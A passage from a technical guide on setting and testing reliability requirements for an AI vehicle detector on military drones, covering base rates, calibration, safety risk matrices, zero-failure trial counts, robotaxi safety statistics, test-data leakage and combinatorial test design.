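| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alerts are correct, so precision is 31 percent. The detector raises a false alert on just one empty tile in fifty, but there are 99 times as many empty tiles as tiles with vehicles.

The share of tiles that contain vehicles is the base rate, here 1 percent. If *s* is sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

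precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With 10 vehicle tiles in 10,000, the same detector's precision falls to about 4 percent. In a test set where half the tiles contain vehicles, it rises to 98 percent. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that rare classes may need to be over-represented in the data for a model to classify them properly, and testers also need plenty of vehicles to measure sensitivity. But precision measured on a test set with extra vehicles does not apply to the field. The requirement should set limits for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and state the base rate for any precision figure.

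Accuracy, the share of all tiles that the detector gets right, is even less useful here. The detector scores 97.9 percent, but a program that never alerts would score 99 percent. The US Department of Defense makes the same point with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is almost perfectly accurate.

Its guidebook also warns against scores that combine precision and sensitivity into one number, such as F1, their harmonic mean. The detector's F1 is 0.46. A detector with the two figures swapped would find 31 percent of the vehicles but be right in 90 percent of its alerts. A commander would not regard the two detectors as interchangeable, but they have the same F1.

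### Working back from the analyst

A limit on false alarms can be based on how much time users have to check alerts. Suppose one analyst has an hour after each flight and needs 30 seconds per alert, which is enough time for 120 alerts. If 90 of them are correct, up to 30 can be false, or about 0.3 percent of the 9,900 empty tiles. The present detector's 288 alerts would take nearly two and a half hours to check, and a convoy could travel far in that time.

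The detector gives each tile a score between 0 and 1 and alerts when the score passes a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 might reduce false alarms from 2 percent to 0.3 percent but lower sensitivity from 90 percent to 80 percent. Engineers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve, which shows sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The requirement has to specify sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at the same cut-off. Otherwise a supplier can truthfully report 90 percent sensitivity from one setting and 0.3 percent false alarms from the other.

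The term "false-alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Some people use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 69 percent in the example, and others use it for the number of false alarms per hour. The requirement should therefore include the formula.

The requirement should also state whether sensitivity is measured per tile, per vehicle or per convoy, because the three numbers can be very different. Commanders care about convoys, and a detector that misses one lorry in ten will seldom miss a whole convoy unless the same condition, such as shadow, affects every lorry in it.

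### Calibration

Analysts who are short of time will look at the tiles with the highest scores first, so each score needs to match the probability that the tile contains a vehicle. If the detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 tiles that it scores at 0.9 contain a vehicle. If only 60 do, it is overconfident.

Calibration depends on the base rate as well. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the tiles contain vehicles. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a vehicle. In the field, where the odds before looking are 1 to 99, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8 percent chance of a vehicle. An analyst who reads the score as a 90 percent chance will be badly misled. Developers can correct the scores if they know the field base rate, so testers should check calibration at that rate.

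The US guidebook uses the similar phrase "calibrated trust" for something else, namely users who trust a system as much as it deserves.

### A threshold based on harm

One way to decide what result is good enough is to start from the damage that an error could do. The standard method in American military programmes is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. A team identifies a possible mishap, rates its severity and probability, and looks up the risk level in a matrix:

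| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard classes a mishap as catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. It also has a probability level called "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that a September 2023 amendment added civilian harm to the standard. The amendment's definition covers civilian deaths and injuries in military operations, such as those caused by an artillery strike on a civilian ambulance.

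To turn the matrix into a figure for the detector, the team has to estimate how often each step leading to a strike happens. Suppose an ambulance is in view on one flight in 10. The detector marks one ambulance in 50 as a troop lorry, the analyst misses one such error in 20, and the artillery fires on everything the analyst passes on. Multiplying the three fractions gives one strike on an ambulance per 10,000 flights. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. If the team counts per flight, the rate of such strikes has to fall by a factor of 100. If only the detector is improved, it may mislabel only one ambulance in 5,000.

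The result depends heavily on the unit used to express the probability. The standard describes its probability levels over the life of an item, and each programme must document its own numerical definitions. Over a life of 500 flights, the present chain gives each drone about a 5 percent chance of causing such a strike. For that chance to fall below one in a million, the detector could mislabel no more than about one ambulance in 2.5 million, and no army could collect enough pictures to demonstrate that error rate.

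A committee chose the figure of one in a million, according to slides from a 2005 talk made available by NDIA, the American defence industry association. The figure came from munitions, where it had seemed unattainable.

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so the matrix doesn't settle what is acceptable. In practice it determines how formal the authority's decision must be. For High and Serious risks, for instance, a representative of the users must agree before the authority accepts them. A mishap that could kill is rated at least Medium unless the team eliminates the hazard.

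The method is useful because it sets different limits for different errors. A missed lorry and a mislabelled ambulance each count as one wrong tile in an accuracy score, but only the mislabelled ambulance can lead to a strike on a medical crew. The method also shows where safety is easiest to improve. If a computer check against the known positions of ambulances stopped 99 in 100 wrong targets, it would achieve as much as making the detector 100 times better. The standard ranks such engineered features above warnings, and puts procedures and training last. For deadly hazards, teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, so ordering gunners to check the list would not be enough.

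### Where the matrix fits AI badly

The analyst's one-in-twenty probability may be a guess, and multiplying guessed probabilities produces another guess. The standard recognises a similar problem for software, whose probability of failure "cannot be based on historical data". For software, it instead combines severity with the amount of control the software has, and the result determines how much analysis and testing a programme must do.

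If the detector aimed a gun and nobody could intervene, it would be in the highest category of control. Because people could die, the programme would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. A detector that only informs an analyst may be in the fourth of five categories, in which case the programme doesn't have to analyse the design and code. If a programme skips required work, it has to record the gap as a risk and either do the work or have the risk formally accepted.

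Analysing the code of a trained model achieves little because the model has no readable rules. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from a US Army safety office, judged that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. It listed AI among the subjects planned for the next edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882F.

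The same briefing recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that also finds hazards in which no component fails. Analysts consider four ways an action can be unsafe: the system does not take it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For the detector, these are a missed convoy, a false alert, an alert that arrives after the convoy has moved, and a mark that stays on the map after the lorry has left. A drafter who looked only at sensitivity and false alarms would miss the last two. Mutuel calls STPA an avenue and not a complete solution, which seems right because the method produces requirements and test cases but no probabilities.

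### A threshold based on the present method

The British option of showing that a new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" takes the performance of the present method as the standard, which avoids the question of how much harm is tolerable. French law contains a principle of the same name for automated road transport. STRMTG, a French state transport safety service, explains it in the *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*. Railway engineers use a similar principle. *Railway applications* (2001), a technical report on safety requirements, describes how they derive tolerable hazard rates from existing systems without explicitly calculating the resulting risk.

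The argument for equivalence, which requires a system to do at least as well as the present method, is that people already accept that method, faults included. If analysts miss three vehicles in ten, it would be odd to reject a detector for missing one in ten. Paragraph 208 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 applies the idea to route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the route.

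The US Department of Defense's guidebook uses "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is hard to establish. The phrase could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. Human results vary widely, especially on the kinds of task that AI is likely to take over.

Analysts and a detector with the same error rate can also produce different numbers of errors if they search different numbers of tiles. Suppose analysts have time to look at only 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles from a flight, and wrongly report a vehicle on 0.3 percent of the empty ones. They will make about three false reports per flight, while a detector with the same rate that searches every tile will make about 30. The analysts will also miss every vehicle on the tiles they don't search. If the 100 vehicles are evenly spread and the analysts find 85 percent of those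 on the tiles they see, they will find only eight or nine. A detector with a sensitivity of 60 percent would miss more of the vehicles on the tiles it searches, but would find 60 over the whole flight. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole flight, with missed vehicles and false reports counted separately.

Drones running the same model also make the same mistakes. If one of twelve misses an unusual lorry, the others will miss it too, whereas twelve analysts make different mistakes and a colleague may notice one.

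Requiring equivalence with the present method in each listed condition prevents good summer results from hiding poor winter ones, but it takes more testing. Equivalence is also too low a target where the present method is poor. *Measuring Reliability*, a British training card produced with Dstl, treats equivalence as a minimum and suggests that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. JSP 936 is less strict and says only that equivalence "may be appropriate".

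### When nobody has measured the analysts

Testing whether a system performs as well as the present method requires a figure for the present method's performance, which the army may not have. The figure can't be calculated from the army's archives, because analysts filed no reports on the lorries they missed.

The best remedy is to measure how well analysts find vehicles before writing the requirement. Testers place vehicles on a range and log their positions, then have ordinary analysts, with their normal workload and equipment, search the same pictures that the detector will search. The logged positions serve as the correct answers, because if analysts labelled the pictures, the test would measure only how well they agree with each other.

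Suppose 12 analysts find between 70 and 93 vehicles in 100, with a median of 85. The army has to choose which level of performance the detector should match. The median is reasonable if the detector will replace a typical analyst, but a tired analyst working at night is a fairer comparison if it will take over night shifts. If the army chooses the median, the requirement should state "at least 85 in 100" instead of "as well as humans", which removes most of the ambiguity that the American guidebook objects to.

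Sometimes no human has ever done the job, so there is no human performance to measure. In France, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* provides for a detailed risk analysis in a similar case, when there are neither technical standards for the complete system nor an acceptable reference system. For the detector, a team would return to the chain of events and its guessed probabilities. The team can improve the guesses by running the detector for some months with no one acting on its output, and recording how often ambulances appear and how often analysts catch its mistakes.

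### A declared level

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider chooses the accuracy metric and declares the result. Buyers can compare declared results and hold the provider to them.

The detector's makers could truthfully declare 97.9 percent accuracy, or 98 percent precision on a balanced test set, and a buyer could not tell from either figure that two in three alerts are false in the field. To judge whether 98 percent is good enough, the buyer needs the counts of true and false positives and negatives, the mix of conditions in the test set and the cut-off for raising an alert.

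The Act exempts purely military systems, but an army can require the seller by contract to declare these details, and then check the declared figures on its own pictures. Declarations work well as a supplement, but using them as the only threshold leaves the decision to the seller.

### The finished requirement

The methods suit different parts of the requirement, so a good one will probably combine them. For the detector, the result might be:

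| Subject | Requirement | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The listed conditions, extended to cover at least 60 percent of last year's missions | Flight log |
| Sensitivity | At least 85 in 100 tiles with vehicles, in each type of terrain | Measured median of the analysts |
| False alarms | At most 3 in 1,000 empty tiles, at the same cut-off | One analyst, one hour per flight |
| Ambulances | At most 1 in 500 marked as a military vehicle, with a position check that stops 9 in 10 of the remaining errors | Chain of events leading to a strike |
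| Calibration | Of the alerts scored near 0.9, between 85 and 95 in 100 correct, at a base rate of 1 percent | How analysts use the scores |
| Fully netted vehicles | No minimum, but the supplier declares the figure | Commanders' need to know |

The present detector fails the requirement. It raises too many false alarms at a cut-off of 0.5 and misses too many vehicles at 0.8, so the developers now know what to improve.

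JSP 936 also advises drafters to state in each requirement how the team will demonstrate that it has been met. For sensitivity, the drafters could specify an independent test dataset from flights over the actual region. A detector whose true sensitivity is 80 percent can score 85 percent in a short test by luck, so drafters who require "at least 85 in 100" also have to set the level of confidence that paragraph 76 calls for.

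## How many trials a reliability claim needs

A detector that finds 80 percent of vehicles on average has a 41 percent chance of scoring 85 percent or better in a test of 20 vehicle tiles, but only about a 2 percent chance in a test of 300. Chance affects the score less in a larger test, and the required size is easiest to calculate if we assume that the system makes no mistakes during the test.

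### The zero-failure formula

Let *R* be the probability that the system succeeds in one trial, whether a trial is a tile, a flight or a mile. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A system with 90 percent reliability has a 35 percent chance of succeeding in 10 trials in a row, but a slightly less than 5 percent chance of succeeding in 29. Testers who see 29 successes in 29 trials can therefore claim at least 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, because a less reliable system would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing that result.

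For any confidence level *C*, the testers need *R*ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

If the plan allows one failure, the testers have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, which raises the number by more than half:

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
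|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number in the middle column. The 95 percent confidence level means that the procedure would give a correct bound in at least 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. It is not the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

The formula limits the buyer's risk of accepting a bad system but does little to limit the maker's risk of having a good one rejected. A detector with a true reliability of 99.5 percent fails half as often as a 99 percent requirement allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With 473 trials and one failure allowed, its chance of passing is 32 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test, a detector must fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials.

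Testers have to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after one failure, a detector with exactly 99 percent reliability has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

### When there are many failures

Suppose the detector finds 270 of 300 vehicle tiles, or 90 percent. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit this result. To find the lower limit of the 95 percent interval, the testers calculate how often a worse detector would find 270 or more tiles by luck. That would happen about 16 percent of the time at a true sensitivity of 88 percent, but only 2.5 percent of the time at 86 percent, so 86 percent is the lower limit. The upper limit is the sensitivity at which finding 270 or fewer would be equally unlikely, which is about 93 percent.

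The bell-curve approximation that many people use instead is inaccurate when failures are few. After 299 successes in 299 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the detector perfect.

For a requirement of "at least 85 in 100", only the lower end of the confidence interval matters, so the testers can put the whole 5 percent chance of error there. The detector then has to find 266 of the 300 tiles, or 88.7 percent, to demonstrate a rate of at least 85 percent.

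### Separate conditions

Two types of terrain, three kinds of weather and two times of day make 12 combinations. Showing 99 percent reliability in each combination separately takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials without a failure. If the testers spread only 299 trials over the 12 combinations, each gets about 25, and 25 successes in a row support a claim of only 89 percent reliability for that combination.

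Even a system with a true reliability of 99.9 percent in every combination will probably fail such a test. It has a 74 percent chance of passing one set of 299 trials and a 3 percent chance of passing all 12. A sensible compromise is to require the high figure for the combinations where a failure would do most harm and accept a lower one for the rest.

### Frames from the same flight

Neighbouring frames from one flight share the same sun, the same ground and often the same lorries. If the detector misses a lorry in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if frames from one flight are no more alike than frames from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. With *n* frames in total and *m* from each flight, the equivalent number of independent frames is about

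*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.2, 300 frames from 10 flights are equivalent to 300 / 6.8, or about 44, independent frames. If the detector makes no mistakes, 44 independent frames support a claim of 93 percent reliability instead of 99. Taking more frames from the same flights hardly helps, because each flight can count as at most 1/*r* independent frames, which is 5 here. Even with 1,000 frames from each, the 10 flights would be equivalent to fewer than 50. Adding flights helps more, and 68 flights with 30 frames each provide the equivalent of 299 independent frames.

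Testers can estimate *r* from how much failure rates varied between flights in earlier tests. A test without failures has no such variation to measure, so a supplier who wants a favourable result can assume independence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a safety monitor in a self-driving car, and in their example this assumption gave the most optimistic result. In the models that allowed some doubt about independence, the lowest justifiable confidence rose at first as failure-free decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

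### The limit for rare failures

Requirements for civil airliners allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say this is not unreasonable, since it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They ask whether anyone could show that software meets this requirement.

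If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when the two times are equal, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. To show an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would need to run the program for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer.

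Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing reveals the frequent faults early, so the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

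According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate, their makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

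### What robotaxi mileage has changed

Robotaxi companies now have far more than 100 cars. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi operator, reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Its online safety data show a total of 271.3 million by the end of June. The fleet would have passed 275 million in July at its rate of about 51 million miles a quarter.

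That figure applies only if nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, by the same calculation that raises 299 trials to 473 after one failure. The company accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is already strong. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent if the human figure is right. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per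 million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, so these miles lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are down by 82 percent. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain a fall that large. However, the comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

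The mileage is also evidence on a different question from the one in the RAND study. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected to the study's assumption of 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which is harder than judging a fleet that has already operated on a large scale. An army deciding whether to field a new weapon faces the harder question and doesn't have data from hundreds of millions of miles of operation.

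### Counting what people already know

Developers usually have some evidence about a system before its first field trial, and Bayesian statistics lets them count it. The assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results arrive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious version of this method to recalculate the RAND figure. The assessor states a target failure rate and a degree of confidence that the car already meets it. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

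Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure, before road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The odds are 9 to 1. For 95 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. If *k* is that factor, *p* the human death rate per mile and *e* the target rate, the number of miles without a death is approximately

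ln(*k*) / (*p* − *e*),

which comes to 69 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure starts from odds of 1 to 9. The factor is then 171, and the cars need 476 million miles, far more than the 275 million of the standard calculation.

The reduction in testing therefore depends on a good reason for the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety monitors, separate from the machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A company's record is weaker support. If a development method has met its reliability goal in all *n* earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 92 percent, but few developers can document ten products that reached such goals.

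### Testing the hard cases more often

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer trials. They include dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then multiply each result by the ratio of the situation's frequency in real use to its frequency in the test.

Suppose an ambulance drives in the middle of a military convoy on one flight in 10,000, and the testers suspect that the detector is most likely to mislabel it there. They simulate 2,000 flights and include this situation in half of them. The detector mislabels the ambulance in 20 of those 1,000 flights and in none of the others. The testers weight each failure by 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 20 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is two failures per million flights. To demonstrate a rate that low with ordinary flights, they would need about 1.5 million flights without a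 failure.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-10,000 figure and the simulation. If ambulances join convoys ten times as often as the testers think, the failure rate is ten times as high. A dangerous situation that nobody suspected is a worse problem. The other 1,000 simulated flights had no failures, but that rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 for ordinary flights. The figure of two per million therefore also assumes that the testers have found the dangerous situations. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods usually need validated models or detailed data.

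### Counting lesser events

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The proposal assumes that the same share of crashes will be fatal as with human drivers. Bishop's reason is that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags.

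That share can change if the cars have different kinds of crash, as Waymo's data indicate they do. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, those between vehicles at intersections are down by 95 percent, but front-to-rear ones by only 41 percent. So far the worst crashes have fallen most, so the crash count is a conservative measure of Waymo's safety. Another system could avoid minor collisions but still have occasional severe crashes at high speed.

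Near misses have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the analyst catches 19 of every 20 ambulances that the detector marks as troop lorries, so the army could count the catches and estimate how many errors get through. But analysts who come to trust the detector may check less carefully, and they would then record fewer catches while the danger to ambulances rose.

### Asking less of the system

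If nobody can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, designers can build the system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety case could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). About 30,000 demands without a failure can support that figure. A separate safety mechanism has to provide any further reliability the system needs.

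Two safeguards that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in 10 million demands only if their failures are independent, which they seldom are. When separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the combined versions were more reliable than a single one, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. This is partly because an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for another's. In the drone example, a newly arrived ambulance of an unfamiliar type may be missing from both the training pictures and the list of known ambulance positions. The detector and the position check would then fail together.

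An operator can also restrict a system to conditions that somebody can check. Waymo did this when it paused driverless freeway rides after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

A related approach is to start with a small fleet and enlarge it as failure-free experience accumulates, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. This assumes that later use will resemble early use, and confidence may not recover after a failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's analyses, a single failure left a cautious assessor unable to regain 95 percent confidence, however long the system then ran without another.

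### Why an update puts earlier evidence in doubt

All these calculations treat the system as fixed. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Retraining is harder to judge than a repair to ordinary code, because it leaves no short list of changed lines to inspect. The US Department of Defense says that testers struggle to generalise from particular tests partly because AI systems change so quickly.

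Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a car must drive without a death after a software update. In their example, the car had already driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed before the update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the earlier evidence carries over. At 99 percent certainty, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80 percent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. It needs more because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version met a demanding target, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

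Waymo's figures combine all its software versions, because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, and Waymo approves each release through a separate process. At about 17 million miles a month, its whole fleet would need four months on one version to collect 69 million miles. If a company updates its software more often than that, no version reaches that mileage, and the argument for each release depends mainly on reasons to think the change did no harm.

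## Testing on held-back data and in simulation

The formulas for the number of trials assume that the test pictures are new to the model and resemble the ones it will receive in service. A detector may find 299 vehicles in 299 tiles because it is accurate, or because it was trained on almost the same tiles. Testers rule out the second explanation by controlling who may use which data.

### Training, validation, test and independent test data

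The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), divides a programme's data into four sets. Paragraph 156 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 divides data into three sets and uses the word "test" differently.

| American name | Permitted use | Who works with it | Closest British name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model's parameters | Developers | Training data |
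| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting the training settings | Developers | Test data |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Developers and testers | None |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic use | Testers only | Verification data |

British developers use their "test data" to decide when to stop training a model. If a supplier reports a score of 95 percent on test data, the pictures in that data may therefore have influenced the model.

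The independent set must not share any item with the other three. It has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include out-of-distribution examples, which are unlike the training data. The operational testers and a "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager hold it back.

Keeping the test data secret matters because developers learn from every result they see. If the detector fails on five pictures of ambulances, they will add similar pictures to the training data, and the next score will rise by more than the detector has improved. The out-of-distribution examples cover conditions, such as snow, that would be missing from a random tenth of the data collected in summer. They need a separate score because good results on the summer data would otherwise hide poor results in those conditions.

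JSP 936 advises teams to collect verification data separately where possible, with cases "inside, on, and beyond the boundary conditions". If the detector is meant to work in visibility down to 5 km, that means pictures taken at 6, 5 and 4 km. When teams split a single dataset instead, they should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. A random split of summer pictures would pass that check but wouldn't test the detector in other seasons. JSP 936's paragraphs on data assign the verification set to a separate team but don't expressly forbid showing it to the developers, so a careful buyer would add that ban to the contract.

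### How a score becomes too high

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during development. This can happen by accident with video, for example if the developers shuffle all the frames from their flights and put 20 percent in the test set. The chance that the frames just before and just after a test frame are both in the test set too is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the other 96 percent of test frames have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. If the detector finds 99 percent of the vehicles in those frames and 85 percent in new ones, it will score about 98 percent on the test set, but the army will get 85 percent on new footage.

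Read literally, the American ban on shared items would still allow nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets, because a frame taken a fraction of a second later is a different picture. The remedy is to assign each whole flight, and preferably each place and date, to only one of the sets.

Developers also enlarge their datasets with brightened or rotated copies of images. If they make the copies before separating the training and test data, some versions of the same image will end up in both sets. The US Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook that developers supply a data card, a short record of where the data came from, when and why they were collected, and every transformation since. Testers can use it to check whether the developers split the data before making the copies.

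Several signs point to leakage:

- The score drops sharply when the developers split the data by flight and train again.
- Sensitivity falls steadily as the test pictures become less similar to the nearest training picture.
- The detector still alerts when a tester paints over the lorry, because it has memorised the field.

The second check requires the training data, which testers may not have. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis, Freeman and colleagues (2024) point out that companies often own these data, and that the government may be unable to share its own sensitive pictures with them. They suggest that developers pass on summaries. In their example of a drone system that finds people and vehicles, a heat map showed that most errors occurred near the edges of the picture. Such a summary helps testers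 plan a test, but it wouldn't reveal a duplicate.

Reusing test tiles inflates a score even when no test picture leaks into the training data. A detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 percent has about a 4 percent chance of finding at least 266 of the 300 tiles, as the earlier requirement demands. If the developers try 20 equally good versions on the same tiles and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 57 percent. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. A tester would see the score rise from version to version on the old tiles and drop on new ones. The US Department of Defense wants the independent test set to grow over time, which helps reduce this inflation and also helps cover new conditions.

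### Covering every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing is a way of choosing a few combinations of conditions that still bring every condition together with every other. Take four conditions from the detector's domain, with three values each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Ground | Height of sun | Altitude | Netting over vehicle |
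|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare field | Low | 300 m | None |
| 2 | Bare field | Medium | 450 m | Quarter |
| 3 | Bare field | High | 600 m | Half |
| 4 | Crops | Low | 450 m | Half |
| 5 | Crops | Medium | 600 m | None |
| 6 | Crops | High | 300 m | Quarter |
| 7 | Village | Low | 600 m | Quarter |
| 8 | Village | Medium | 300 m | Half |
| 9 | Village | High | 450 m | None |

Four conditions with three values each form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed. The reduction in tests grows quickly as conditions are added. Thirteen conditions with three values each have about 1.6 million possible combinations, but 27 tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

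The testers then collect pictures for each row. Twenty-nine pictures without a failure support a claim of 90 percent reliability, so testing nine rows to that level takes 261 pictures, while testing all 81 combinations would take 2,349. If only tests 3, 4 and 8 go badly, half netting is the likely cause, since only those rows include it.

Before building such a table, testers can remove impossible combinations, such as a high sun in a northern midwinter. They should also add the limits of the domain. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a small set of driving tests this way, using the boundary values of each factor and every two- or three-way combination of the factors that matter.

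The nine tests cover every pair but only 36 of the 108 possible triples. They leave out, for example, a half-netted lorry seen from 600 metres in low sun. The American manual defines combinatorial testing as covering "all possible interactions", which is much more than a table of pairs can do. The US Department of Defense is more careful in its guidebook, warning that such designs can miss the worst cases, which may lie between the tested points.

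The average over a table of pairs is also a poor estimate of average performance in the field. Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of vehicles without nets, 90 percent of those under quarter nets and 60 percent of those under half nets. The table gives each kind equal weight, so the average is about 82 percent. If 80 percent of real vehicles have no net, 15 percent have a quarter net and 5 percent have a half net, the detector finds 92.5 percent of vehicles in the field. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment on this problem, in which the test data resembled the training data less and less as the tests went from pairs to triples to combinations of four.

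### Measuring how much of the domain a test set covers

Paragraph 173 of JSP 936 calls for evidence that testing was sufficient, including figures on coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). European aviation may get a stricter rule. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) quotes a planned requirement from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set".

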